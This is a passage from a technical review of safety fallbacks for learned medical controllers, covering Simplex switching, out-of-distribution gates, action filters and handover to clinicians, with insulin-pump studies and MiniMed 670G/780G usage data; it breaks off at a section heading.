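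One way around these trade-offs is to choose the fallback according to what triggered it. The trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* does this for insulin delivery. If sensor readings stop, the pump returns to its preprogrammed delivery within 30 minutes, which limits both under- and overdelivery. If readings show glucose at or below 77 mg/dL or falling rapidly, the system suspends insulin.

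### When stopping treatment is the dangerous choice

Stopping an insulin pump for an hour usually does little harm, but several hours without delivery can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, because pump users have no long-acting insulin in reserve. Propofol wears off much faster, and a patient may wake during surgery if the infusion stops. A ventilator has no safe "off" setting for a patient who cannot breathe unaided.

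The table gives a plausible short-term fallback for each treatment. These are illustrations, not tested designs.

| Treatment | If it stops | Cautious for a short time | When that choice fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Glucose rises over hours | No insulin if glucose is low or falling, otherwise the basal rate | A blocked tube keeps insulin from reaching the patient |
| Propofol | The patient may wake within minutes | The last steady rate, with an alarm to the anaesthetist | Blood pressure is collapsing |
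| Ventilation | Oxygen runs out within minutes | Preset breaths within limits that protect the lungs | The breathing tube is blocked or disconnected |

Sepsis is another case where doing nothing can be the riskiest option. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) trained a treatment model on intensive-care records. Each hour, the model chooses among nine combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and estimates a range of outcomes for each. For patients who later died, "no treatment" had the largest estimated probability of death, and Nanayakkara and colleagues conclude that even one untreated hour could be fatal in such states. In healthier patients, the nine options had similar values because the next hour's treatment could correct a mistake.

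These are a model's estimates from past records, so they don't prove that treatment would have saved those patients. The records also leave out families' decisions to stop intensive treatment. Some patients may have gone untreated because they were already expected to die, which would make withholding treatment look more harmful than it was. Still, a fallback of "do nothing until a doctor arrives" would need strong justification here.

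### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a standard design in control engineering for combining a capable controller with a safe one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with dual steering wheels and brakes, in which the learner drives and the instructor takes over when necessary. In Simplex, the learner is a controller that engineers cannot verify, such as a neural network, and the instructor is a simpler, verifiable one.

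The trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the learned controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to the design. For example, a car's fallback might only be able to brake, which wouldn't get the car to its destination but would be enough to avoid a collision.

The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the system within its safety limits from that state onward, which may be impossible even if the system is within those limits now.

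Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, illustrate this with a simulated rover that must stay at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, it needs another 0.2 metres to brake, and they add one centimetre for gaps between its sensors, so it must start braking at least 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle. If it is still at top speed 0.3 metres away, it has not yet broken the limit but can no longer brake in time to avoid breaking it.

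The switch therefore checks where the proposed action would take the rover in the next time step before carrying it out. Phan and colleagues describe three ways to do this: simulate one step, calculate every state the system could reach in one step, or shrink the recoverable region by the maximum distance the state can move in that step.

A Simplex switch depends on whether the fallback can still rescue the system, while an OOD gate depends on how familiar the state is. The switch would respond to the patient at 58 mg/dL and falling, whom an OOD gate could miss, but by then it would be too late for the pump to help.

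The design also limits the capable controller when the fallback is weak. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the capable controller can operate only where the trusted one is certified to recover. They give a mobile robot several fallbacks and switch between them according to context, which enlarges the region where the capable controller can operate. A pump with both a "stop" and a "basal rate" fallback is a crude version of this.

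A fallback that uses model-predictive control is difficult to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that verification. In simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, their system prevented collisions even though its neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. But such checks have to predict what an action will do, which is easier for aircraft than for a patient with an unnoticed infection.

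### The dose that cannot be taken back

Recovery is harder with insulin because the pump can add it but not remove it. The fallback is to stop the pump. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person's glucose is 140 mg/dL. Each unit of insulin beyond what they need to keep it steady lowers it by 40 mg/dL, and stopping the basal supply for an hour offsets 20 mg/dL of that fall.

| Excess insulin already delivered | Lowest glucose without the fallback | Lowest glucose with the fallback |
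|---|---|---|
| 2.0 units | 60 mg/dL | 80 mg/dL |
| 2.5 units | 40 mg/dL | 60 mg/dL |
| 3.0 units | 20 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL |

If the safety limit is a glucose level of 54 mg/dL, the fallback keeps the patient above it with 2.5 excess units of insulin, but not with 3, even if the pump stops immediately.

The sensor may read 140 in all three cases, because the insulin has barely started to work. A gate that uses only glucose readings can't distinguish them, so it also needs the record of insulin delivered. It needs to check each dose before the pump delivers it. If the patient already has 2.5 excess units and the learned controller proposes another 0.5, the gate has to trigger before that dose is delivered. If it triggers at the next reading, five minutes later, the patient's glucose will be heading for 40 even with the pump off.

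For glucose *G* and excess insulin *E*, the state is recoverable in this example if

*G* − 40*E* + 20 ≥ 54

At a glucose of 140, that allows up to 2.65 excess units. With 2.5 already delivered, any further excess above 0.15 units is irreversible in the sense used here.

The formula depends on knowing that a unit lowers glucose by 40. If exercise raises that to 50, an excess of 2.5 units would take glucose to 35 even with the fallback, and the most the patient could safely have is 2.12 units. An OOD gate is meant to trigger when the patient may not be responding as expected, which is also when the calculated boundary is least reliable. The gate therefore needs a larger safety margin than a Simplex calculation based on the simulator suggests.

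Whether a state is recoverable also depends on who is present. Sugar might rescue someone with 3 excess units of insulin if they are at lunch with a friend, but perhaps not if they are asleep alone. A fallback that relies on the patient eating needs an alarm that reliably wakes them.

### A simulated pancreas with the pump off

Phan and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a simulated artificial pancreas. Their fallback stops insulin delivery, for the reason above. Before each dose, the switch simulates what would happen if the pump delivered it and then stopped. If glucose could fall below 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL), the fallback takes over.

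They deliberately gave the learned controller too little training. On its own, it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. They then ran it with the switch for 10,000 runs and retrained it whenever the fallback was in charge. The switch triggered in 250 of the first 400 runs and never again. The retrained controller completed all 1,000 test runs without reaching an unrecoverable state.

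This is good evidence that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold. The simulated patient follows the same equations that the switch uses for its predictions, and both controllers receive the patient's full state, which no glucose sensor provides. The recoverability test also covers only low glucose, so leaving the pump off forever would pass, even though a real patient would develop ketoacidosis.

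For a person with diabetes, staying too long on a fallback that gives no insulin is unsafe, so the rule for switching back to the learned controller affects safety. Phan and colleagues write that this rule does not affect safety, but that is true only of the harm their test covers.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the capable controller stayed off until a person turned it on again. That could suit an operating theatre, where an anaesthetist is present, but if a pump switched to its fallback while its user was asleep, it could stay on the fallback for most of the night.

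Automatically returning control whenever the OOD score drops below the threshold can make control switch back and forth. With a threshold of 3.0 and scores of 2.9, 3.1, 2.8 and 3.2, control would change hands at every reading after the first. Each controller might then dose for the same high glucose before the other's dose has taken effect.

A gap between the thresholds for taking over and handing back prevents much of this. The fallback could take over above 3.0 and hand back control only below 2.0. Phan and colleagues use distances in the same way. At top speed, their rover brakes if an obstacle would come within 0.41 metres, but control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves room for several more steps.

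A minimum dwell time, during which control cannot return to the learned controller, helps when scores swing widely. Half an hour is long for propofol but short for insulin, so the dwell time should reflect how fast the drug works. The fallback action should still be able to change during this period, because a patient whose glucose starts rising may need to move from no insulin to the basal rate.

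For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues use a third rule: they simulate the learned controller for the next ten steps and return control to it only if the switch would not trigger during that time. This is more informative than a score on the current state, but it depends on a patient model that may be unreliable when the state is unfamiliar.

The gate can also keep itself triggered. A state with four hours of history contains the fallback's doses, and the learned controller may never have withheld insulin for an hour in training. The score could then stay high because of what the fallback did, long after the original cause has gone. Developers can run the fallback in the simulator to check whether the score comes back down.

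### Starting with the right drug record

Whichever controller takes over needs an accurate record of the drug already given. Suppose a patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 120, and 2 units of insulin are still active, each of which will lower glucose by 40. The active insulin will bring glucose to the target, so no more is needed. A fallback that starts with an empty record would give another 2 units and lower glucose to 40 mg/dL.

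A PID controller keeps a running total of past errors. If that total keeps growing while another controller is running, the PID controller may give far too large a dose when it takes over. Engineers therefore reset the total at the handover so that the first dose is reasonable.

A fallback can start from the learned controller's latest proposal in some systems, but not in all. In the particle accelerator described earlier, Saxena and Scheinker start the fallback from the magnet settings that the learned controller recommends. This avoids a slow search from an arbitrary starting point, and later steps can correct a poor setting. An insulin fallback should start from what the pump has delivered, because the learned controller's proposal may be the dose the gate just rejected.

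Returning control to the automatic system requires the same care. If a patient injects insulin with a syringe while the pump is in manual mode, the pump has no record of it. Medtronic's *Returning to Auto Mode* warns users of its MiniMed 670G pump that automatic delivery could then give too much insulin, and tells them to ask a clinician how long to wait. The pump also delays the return to automatic delivery while it updates its record of active insulin, which can take up to five hours according to Medtronic's *Auto Mode Readiness quick reference*.

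### Handing over to a clinician

The fallback can rarely be a clinician alone. A clinician seems the safest choice, but needs time to notice the alarm, reach the patient, work out what has happened and act. This might take under a minute for an anaesthetist at the bedside, or 20 minutes for a doctor covering several wards at night. Something automatic has to keep the patient safe in the meantime.

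The alarm should display the reason the gate triggered, along with recent readings and doses. For example, "Glucose has fallen half as much as expected for 90 minutes" suggests checking the tube and looking for infection, while "Unfamiliar state" doesn't indicate what to check.

Even a good alarm can fail if it creates too much work for staff. On a ward of 20 patients, one trigger per patient every eight hours makes 60 a day. If only one in four is correct, as in the previous section's example, staff would answer 45 unnecessary alarms a day. People who deal with many false alarms start to respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. Lowering the threshold might then make patients less safe, even though the gate would catch more out-of-distribution inputs.

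Clinicians' loss of practice is harder to fix. The better the learned controller is, the less often clinicians set doses themselves, and the cases that reach them are the unusual ones. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that their sepsis model became less certain as patients deteriorated, because such states were rare in the records and had many causes. A gate using that uncertainty would hand over control mostly when patients were getting sicker and a wrong decision was hardest to reverse. Regular sessions of manual control could maintain clinicians' skills, but some patients would then get the slower or less precise treatment.

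An alternative is to keep the clinician involved throughout. Nanayakkara and colleagues propose a score for each treatment that combines its expected outcome with how likely clinicians would be to choose it, and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The clinician sets the weight of each part. This avoids a sudden handover but requires a clinician's attention at every hourly decision.

### What happened with the MiniMed 670G

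The MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in September 2016, gives some idea of how people live with frequent handovers. It was the first commercial hybrid closed-loop system, meaning it adjusted background insulin automatically but users still had to announce meals. It had no learned controller or OOD gate, but it left Auto Mode under set conditions.

The pump had two levels of fallback. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes the first, a constant rate calculated from past insulin delivery that ignores current sensor readings. The pump switched to it in any of these cases:

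- It had delivered insulin at its minimum limit for two and a half hours or at its maximum for four.
- Sensor readings had been missing for more than five minutes or seemed too low.
- A blood test differed from the sensor by 35% or more.

If the user didn't resolve the problem within 90 minutes, the pump went into manual mode. Some alarms, including those for high glucose and blocked insulin flow, also ended automatic control.

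The second handover ended automatic dosing. According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, users who wanted the pump to suspend insulin at low glucose then had to turn that feature on themselves. Someone who slept through the alarm could therefore be left without automatic dosing or low-glucose suspension.

In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents averaged 8.4 exits from Auto Mode a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 in the third month. They had structured training, so users without it may have had more exits early on.

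Many people also used automatic mode less over time. Cari Berget and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults in *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (2020). Time in Auto Mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth, by which point 30% had stopped using it. In a later conference abstract, Berget reported that 49% of young users had stopped within a year. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reports higher use but a similar decline, from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months, and 10 of 71 children stopped using the system.

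Adults also stopped using Auto Mode. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 patients aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped by three months and 33% by a year. Of the 26 who had stopped by a year, 16 gave sensor problems as a reason, three gave fear of low glucose and three gave difficulty getting supplies.

These figures don't isolate the effect of handovers, because users also had to calibrate the sensor, answer alarms and enter their meals. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports that 21 of the 28 young people who left Auto Mode in Berget's study also stopped wearing the sensor. Berget suggested that the sensor might be the main obstacle, and also pointed to the perceived workload.

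The studies show that a fallback can become a large part of the treatment. Suppose automatic control keeps glucose in range 75% of the time and the fallback 55% (made-up figures). A patient who spends 51% of the time in automatic mode would average about 65% in range, and one who spends 94% would average about 74%. A developer who tests only the learned controller would miss most of that difference.

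### Fewer exits in newer pumps

Medtronic relaxed the exit rules in the 670G's successor, the MiniMed 780G. Current versions can stay on a fixed basal rate for up to four hours before leaving automatic mode, compared with 90 minutes for the 670G. They can also run at maximum delivery for seven hours instead of four before prompting the user for a blood test.

Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, analysed data from 4,120 users, who spent 94.1% of the time in automatic mode and left it 0.9 times a week on average. The system caused 0.4 of those weekly exits, and users chose the rest. In *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients*, users also averaged about one exit a week, but spent only 85% of the time in automatic mode.

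The larger study probably overstates how well the system works. Most of its authors worked for Medtronic, and the anonymised data did not show how many people had stopped using the system. The average follow-up was also only 54 days, while the drop-out seen with the 670G took months to develop.

The FLAIR trial is more convincing because it compared the 670G directly with the newer system, in adolescents and young adults. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the newer system gave more time in range and fewer alerts, with similar time in hypoglycaemia. Its algorithm also added automatic correction doses, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the relaxed exit rules.

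Still, low glucose was no more common with fewer interruptions. Bailey, a clinician, told The Hospitalist that regulators had first treated forced exits as a safety feature because they assumed that standard treatment was safe. Whether triggering an OOD gate makes patients safer likewise depends on how well they do on the fallback, and it is easy to assume that the fallback is safe.

### Asking a clinician only when the system is uncertain

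Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, try to reduce clinicians' workload by asking them only about uncertain cases. Five networks each estimate the value of five treatments, and the system recommends the treatment with the highest average estimate. For each treatment, the system divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by the absolute value of their average. The uncertainty score is the largest of these ratios, mapped to a range from 0 to 1. If this score exceeds 0.2, the system queries an expert.

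The score has two weaknesses as a gate. It uses the largest disagreement across all five treatments, so a treatment that nobody would choose can trigger a query. It also divides by the average, so it jumps when a treatment's value is near zero, even if the networks differ very little.

A separate set of fixed rules checks vital signs, dose limits and drug conflicts before the system applies a treatment. If blood oxygen is critically low, for example, the system must choose a conservative treatment and query an expert, regardless of the networks' uncertainty.

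Qin and colleagues tested the system on synthetic patients and used software in place of the experts. Partway through, they made the incoming patients about 22 years older. The system queried the experts at 13% of steps, compared with 15% for a standard single-network method and 21% for the most cautious alternative. Every method met the safety rules at every step, so the experiment shows modestly fewer queries but cannot show that asking experts made patients safer. The query rate covers the whole test, so it does not show whether queries increased when the older patients arrived.

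The system collects uncertain cases until it has enough for a batch, then queries experts on a varied sample and uses their labels for further training. This is an efficient way to learn from experts, but it isn't a handover in the usual sense, because a patient whose case waits in the batch gets no help from it. A bedside version would have to send each urgent case immediately and use a safe treatment until an expert responds. At the simulated rate, a ward with 20 patients and hourly decisions would generate about 63 queries a day.

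## Combining the gate with safer training and action filters

Every handover interrupts treatment, so developers have good reason to reduce them. They can train the controller on more varied patients, or train it to avoid states that the data cover poorly. They can also add an action filter, or shield, which blocks or changes a dose when its predicted result is unsafe. Each method handles some of the cases the gate would otherwise have to catch and changes which cases remain.

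### Training on more varied patients

Domain randomisation draws new simulator parameters for each training episode, so the controller can't rely on the quirks of one simulated body. One episode might simulate a person whose glucose falls 30 mg/dL per unit of insulin, and the next a person whose glucose falls 60. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues explain in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) that a policy trained this way should work on a real system whose parameters lie within the randomised range. Schamberg and colleagues used domain randomisation to train their propofol controller, varying how simulated patients process the drug and respond to it.

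*GzDRL* (2026) describes a test on a simulated drone that balances a pole. One controller trained with fixed physics, and another trained with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the controller trained with variation averaged a reward of 643, compared with 440 for the other. Scores differed a lot between episodes, and because the test varied the same parameters as the training, it doesn't show how either controller would handle other kinds of change.

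Insulin research has often used small numbers of virtual patients. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* cites a review of 23 reinforcement learning proposals that used virtual patients. Ten used a single patient, and only three used more than 30.

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on vehicle control, notes that a wider range of training conditions covers larger model errors but makes learning harder and can make the policy more conservative. For example, suppose two people's glucose is 120 mg/dL above target, and a unit of insulin lowers it by 60 in the first person and 30 in the second. They need 2 and 4 units. Because 4 units would take the first person 120 below target, a controller that can't tell them apart has to give both about 2, which leaves the second person 60 above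 target.

Randomisation also can't add what the simulator's equations leave out, such as exercise, so the gate still has to catch the cyclist.

Danesh and colleagues use an OOD score to decide how wide the range should be. They train several critics, networks that estimate an action's long-term value, to predict accurately on data from the ordinary simulator and poorly on data from a slightly more varied one. They measure how much the critics disagree on a small set of recordings from the real system. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, they widen the range and train again. If the disagreement never falls below the threshold, they advise stopping, since the simulator may be varying the wrong things.

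The method was tested on simulated robots and a four-legged robot. It would suit medicine because it needs only recorded data, so no patient has to receive a dose from an unfinished policy. But the recordings would show how patients responded to doses that the policy did not choose, and the critics can produce similar value estimates that are all wrong.

### Penalising what the records do not cover

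A controller that learns from records has a different problem, because it can overestimate treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Conservative Q-learning corrects for this by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + *α* × (average value of all actions − average value of recorded actions)

Minimising this lowers the estimated value of every action and raises the recorded ones back up, so treatments that nobody chose end up looking poor. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to ventilator settings in a system called DeepVent and evaluated it only on past records.

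The penalty applies to actions, so it does little about the states they lead to. A program could raise a vasopressor by a small, ordinary amount every four hours and still reach a combination of dose and blood pressure that no recorded patient had. Yan and colleagues address this with a classifier they call a guardian, which draws a tight boundary around the recorded pairs of state and treatment. Training then maximises the reward subject to a limit on how often the policy is expected to cross the boundary. Their full method also requires blood oxygen to stay at or above 92% and urine output at or above 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, within set tolerances.

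The training data covered 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis. Without the guardian, the policy almost never agreed with the clinicians' treatment. With it, the policy agreed 55% of the time, and its estimated mortality was 1.38%, against 6.32% for the clinicians. The average reward was 51% higher.

It is hard to believe that adjusting fluids and vasopressors could cut deaths by 78%, and that figure was estimated from records rather than measured in patients. The guardian also didn't improve every method. When Yan and colleagues added it to two versions of conservative Q-learning, estimated mortality rose from 4.86% to 5.53% in one and from 4.81% to 5.17% in the other. These increases may simply result from staying closer to what clinicians did.

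The agreement figures are better evidence that the guardian keeps a policy near the records. But during training, a learned model of patients determines the effect of each treatment. If a real patient responds differently, a policy that never crossed the boundary in training can cross it in use. An infection can also push a patient across the boundary, whatever doses the policy chooses. Yan and colleagues contrast their method with shields, which correct actions during use, and argue that such corrections are not feasible in medical treatment. Without some check during use, though, nobody would know that the patient had left the region where the policy is supposed to be reliable.

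### Weaning patients off a heart pump

In cardiogenic shock, the heart pumps too little blood for the organs, and doctors may insert a small pump to help it. As the patient recovers, they turn the pump down step by step, which is called weaning. In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a weaning policy on the records of 379 patients. Few of those patients were unstable with the pump turned low, so the data are sparsest for the states that a bad weaning decision would lead to.

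Their method, CORMPO, estimates the density *p(s, a)* of each state and action in the records and changes the reward *r* accordingly:

adjusted reward = *r* − *λ*(*τ* − log *p(s, a)*)

With a threshold *τ* of −4, a pair with a log density of −6 lowers the reward by 2*λ*. A common pair with a log density of −1 raises it by 3*λ*, whether or not the patient is doing well. The reward also includes a penalty for abrupt changes in pump level and a bonus for turning the pump down while the patient is stable.

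A density penalty does not punish familiar states for having noisy outcomes, as an uncertainty penalty can. When Tumay, Sun and colleagues added noise to 80% of the transitions in a synthetic dataset, the reward of a standard method with an uncertainty penalty fell by 10.6%, while that of CORMPO, which uses a density penalty, fell by less than 0.1%.

On the real records, CORMPO scored 0.687 for keeping the patient stable, against 0.557 for the doctors' own pump levels. It made far fewer abrupt changes (0.018 against 1.79) and had a higher weaning score (0.173 against 0.053). A program that only imitated the doctors had an even higher weaning score (0.345) but kept patients much less stable.

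These scores come from a digital twin, a neural network trained on the same records to predict how a particular patient would respond. The twin therefore has the least data on unstable patients whose pumps are turned low, and those cases matter most for judging whether the penalty works.

### Does better detection make a better policy?

CORMPO's successor, GORMPO, drops the bonus for common states and caps the penalty. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, define it as

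penalty = *λ* tanh(max(*τ* − log *p(s′, a)*, 0))

where *s′* is the predicted next state. A pair whose log density is 2 below the threshold loses 0.96*λ*, and one that is 20 below loses *λ*, hardly any more. The penalty applies only to experience that a learned model generates, not to the records themselves.

They compared five ways to estimate the density. The best detector of unfamiliar data also produced the best policy for the heart pump and for two of three simulated walking robots. On the third robot, a one-legged hopper, the best detector gave an average reward of 95.5, practically the same as the 95.2 without a density penalty, while the detector with the lowest AUROC gave 113.0.

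Tumay, Huang and colleagues conclude that better detection generally helps, except where the dynamics are very uncertain. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests. On one of the two robots where the pattern held, four of the five detectors gave average rewards between 117 and 118, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

Pessimism probably contributed to the hopper result. The weak detector gave such low densities that the penalty may have been near its maximum almost everywhere, which would have kept the policy close to the recorded data. That can help in training, but the same score would make a poor gate because it hardly separates familiar from unfamiliar states.

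In the heart-pump results, all five detectors did well at picking out records to which the researchers had added shifted noise. Yet two of them gave a penalty of zero throughout training, and the policies trained with them kept patients less stable. The noisy records were evidently a poor stand-in for the states that training produced, so a detector that does well on such records may not work well as a gate.

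Other methods did better than GORMPO's policies on some measures. The guardian method of Yan and colleagues kept simulated patients more stable but did little to wean them, and CORMPO made the fewest abrupt changes. All of these comparisons used the learned twin.

### Checking a ventilator policy on a different model

A twin built from physiology is a tougher test than one built from the training records. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning and Digital Twin Verification*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 98 twins from equations for the lungs, blood gases and circulation, and calibrated the parameters on data from patients at a hospital in Aachen. They tested policies trained on data from 11,585 patients in an American database.

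The paper's own policy, T-CQL, is a version of conservative Q-learning that receives a history of states and strengthens the penalty when it is uncertain. The table compares the policies' estimated value on past records with how often they met all the safety limits in the twins. The limits covered blood oxygen, blood carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure.

| Policy | Estimated value on records | Safety limits met in twins |
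|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

DeepVent looked far better than the clinicians on past records but was clearly worse in the twins. A team that relied on the records would have chosen a policy that broke the safety limits more often than the clinicians did. T-CQL did better than the clinicians on both tests, but its lead in the twins was about four patients out of 98, and it still broke at least one limit more than half the time.

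Yu and colleagues suggest that T-CQL's uncertainty could also serve as a warning during use, which would make it a gate score, but they did not test it as one. The score measures how much a network's output varies over the patient's recent history, so it might not rise for a very unusual patient whose condition is steady.

### An action filter for insulin

Kwon and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a filter on unfamiliar patients. They extended the UVA/Padova equations to cover patients with type 1 diabetes who use a pump, patients with type 2 who use a pump, and patients with type 2 who don't. In each group they simulated children, adolescents and adults. The controller recommends extra insulin doses and food, and the simulated patient may decline. Background insulin is fixed.

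With eight learning algorithms, this gave 72 combinations. Each policy was trained on one virtual patient in one-day episodes, then tested on nine others for seven days. The safety targets were at least 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. The index weights low glucose more heavily than high.

On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms averaged 83 to 89% time in range and met the targets for both time in range and risk index. On new patients, the same seven averaged 74 to 78%, with risk indexes from 5.7 to 6.6, and all missed both targets. The eighth averaged only 37% time in range even on the training patients.

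Training on one patient makes a large drop likely. Kwon and colleagues used one patient to reflect how scarce patient data are, but they didn't test how much of the drop a more varied training population would have prevented.

The filter pairs each of the policy's top-rated doses with every possible amount of food. A learned model then forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each pair. The model adapts to the patient by combining several basic response curves, weighted to best fit that person's recent data. If forecast glucose drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the filter makes the policy less likely to choose that pair.

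The table shows the change in time in range when they added the filter, in percentage points.

| Patients | Average of eight algorithms | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with pump | +4.5 | −0.2 | +8.1 |
| Type 2 with pump | +7.8 | +2.0 | +14.2 |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.4 | +0.7 | +11.8 |

The risk index also fell in nearly every case. But among type 2 patients without a pump, glucose became more variable with three of the algorithms, even as time in range improved.

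A simpler filter with fixed limits on glucose and active insulin often did more harm than no filter. It gave large insulin doses for high glucose, which caused lows, and then recommended food, which raised glucose again. But the simpler filter could beat the forecasting filter when the policy was very poor, because the forecasting filter can only choose among doses the policy already favours.

Kwon and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for the forecasting filter that depends on the forecast's accuracy. If the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL in at most 5% of cases, a dose that passes the limit of 80 mg/dL will keep real glucose at 70 mg/dL or above at least 95% of the time. The model's average error in their tests was about 3 mg/dL, but the test data came from the same simulator as the training data. They acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate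 the forecasts.

Another limitation is that Kwon and colleagues switch the filter off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small amounts of noise made it overreact in that range. They rely on the policy there, even though its safety for a new patient was already in doubt. The insulin controller of Liu and colleagues skips its 30-minute forecast check when glucose is high and rising. A faulty sensor that drifts upwards could therefore cause the controller to skip the check just as it is about to give more insulin, although fixed caps on active insulin still apply.

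### Is the result safe, and can the forecast be trusted?

A filter checks whether the predicted result of a dose is safe. A gate checks whether the situation is familiar enough for the prediction to deserve trust. The cyclist from the first section shows the difference. Glucose has dropped to 95 mg/dL with little insulin at work, and the controller proposes 0.1 units. A forecaster that learned from a simulator without exercise might predict that glucose will level off at 88, because there is so little insulin to lower it further. The filter allows the dose. In reality, if glucose keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach 51 in 20 minutes. The gate, with a score of 4.6 against a threshold of 3.0, blocks the dose. (A crude filter that extended the last few readings in a straight line would also have blocked it.)

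Now suppose someone is sitting at home with a glucose of 150 mg/dL and 1 unit of active insulin, and each unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL. The training data contain thousands of similar cases, so the gate's score is low. But the controller has learned a poor dosing policy for these cases and proposes another 1.5 units. With 2.5 units in total, the forecast is 150 − (2.5 × 40) = 50 mg/dL, and only the filter stops the dose.

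At 15:00, neither check helps the woman with the infection. Her readings are ordinary, and a forecast based on them wrongly predicts that one unit will bring her glucose down to 140.

A filter can also approve an unsafe action when its model wrongly predicts a safe outcome outside its training data. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that must avoid two danger zones. The recordings used to train the model never included a car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so a filter using this model would have approved the move. Checking whether the predicted state looked familiar would not have caught the error, because that state was an ordinary one. The score has to cover the current state and the action together.

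An insulin forecaster could go wrong in the same way. If people in its training records usually ate when their glucose neared 85, the model may learn that glucose stops falling there. It would then approve a dose for a patient who is asleep and will not eat.

Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat an untrustworthy prediction as a failure in its own right. They define a safety margin as

margin = min(distance from known danger, *κ*(*ε* − *u*))

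where *u* is the model's uncertainty, *ε* the threshold and *κ* a scaling constant. The margin turns negative if the system enters a known danger or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The filter looks several steps ahead and chooses actions that keep the margin positive, so it can turn back before reaching unfamiliar territory.

They also avoid triggering on ordinary randomness. Several networks each predict a range of outcomes, and *u* is the uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual ones. Before an unannounced lunch, all the networks would predict the same wide range, so *u* would be close to zero. If they predicted different narrow ranges, *u* would be high. This would keep the gate from taking over before every meal, provided the networks have learned how variable meals are.

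In tests with a robot arm, the combined filter kept the robot away from both known and unfamiliar failures. It could work for dangers that the controller's own doses create, such as insulin building up to a level never seen in training. When the patient falls ill, there may be no dose that returns them to a state like those seen in training, so the system still needs a fallback.

### Putting the checks in order

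For an insulin pump, one reasonable sequence at each step would be:

1. Apply fixed rules that need no model, such as no insulin below 60 mg/dL.
2. Score the current state and the proposed dose for unfamiliarity.
3. If the score is low, forecast the result and let the filter reduce the dose if necessary.
4. If the score is high, use the fallback and keep the fixed rules, but do not let the forecast approve a larger dose.

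The last step matters because the filter's forecast may be wrong for the same reason the gate triggered, but a forecast of low glucose could still be a reason to give less insulin.

Developers need to set the gate's threshold with the filter running. The filter's reduced doses, like the fallback's doses, create treatment histories unlike those in the training data, which can raise the OOD score. Retraining the controller with the filter in place makes these histories familiar, but the controller may come to depend on the filter to correct its mistakes.

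*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* combines several of these layers for anaesthesia. Its policy is trained conservatively on records, is constrained by limits on vital signs and can abstain, leaving the decision to the clinician. The study used only past records, so this handover has not yet been tested in practice.

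## Testing whether the gate prevents harm

A patient benefits from the gate only if it triggers in time and the fallback then does better than the learned controller would have done. Most published tests of OOD scores measure how well the score separates familiar data from data that researchers have altered. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues also timed the alarms, but no fallback took over, so they couldn't test whether an alarm would have helped.

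### What detection accuracy leaves out

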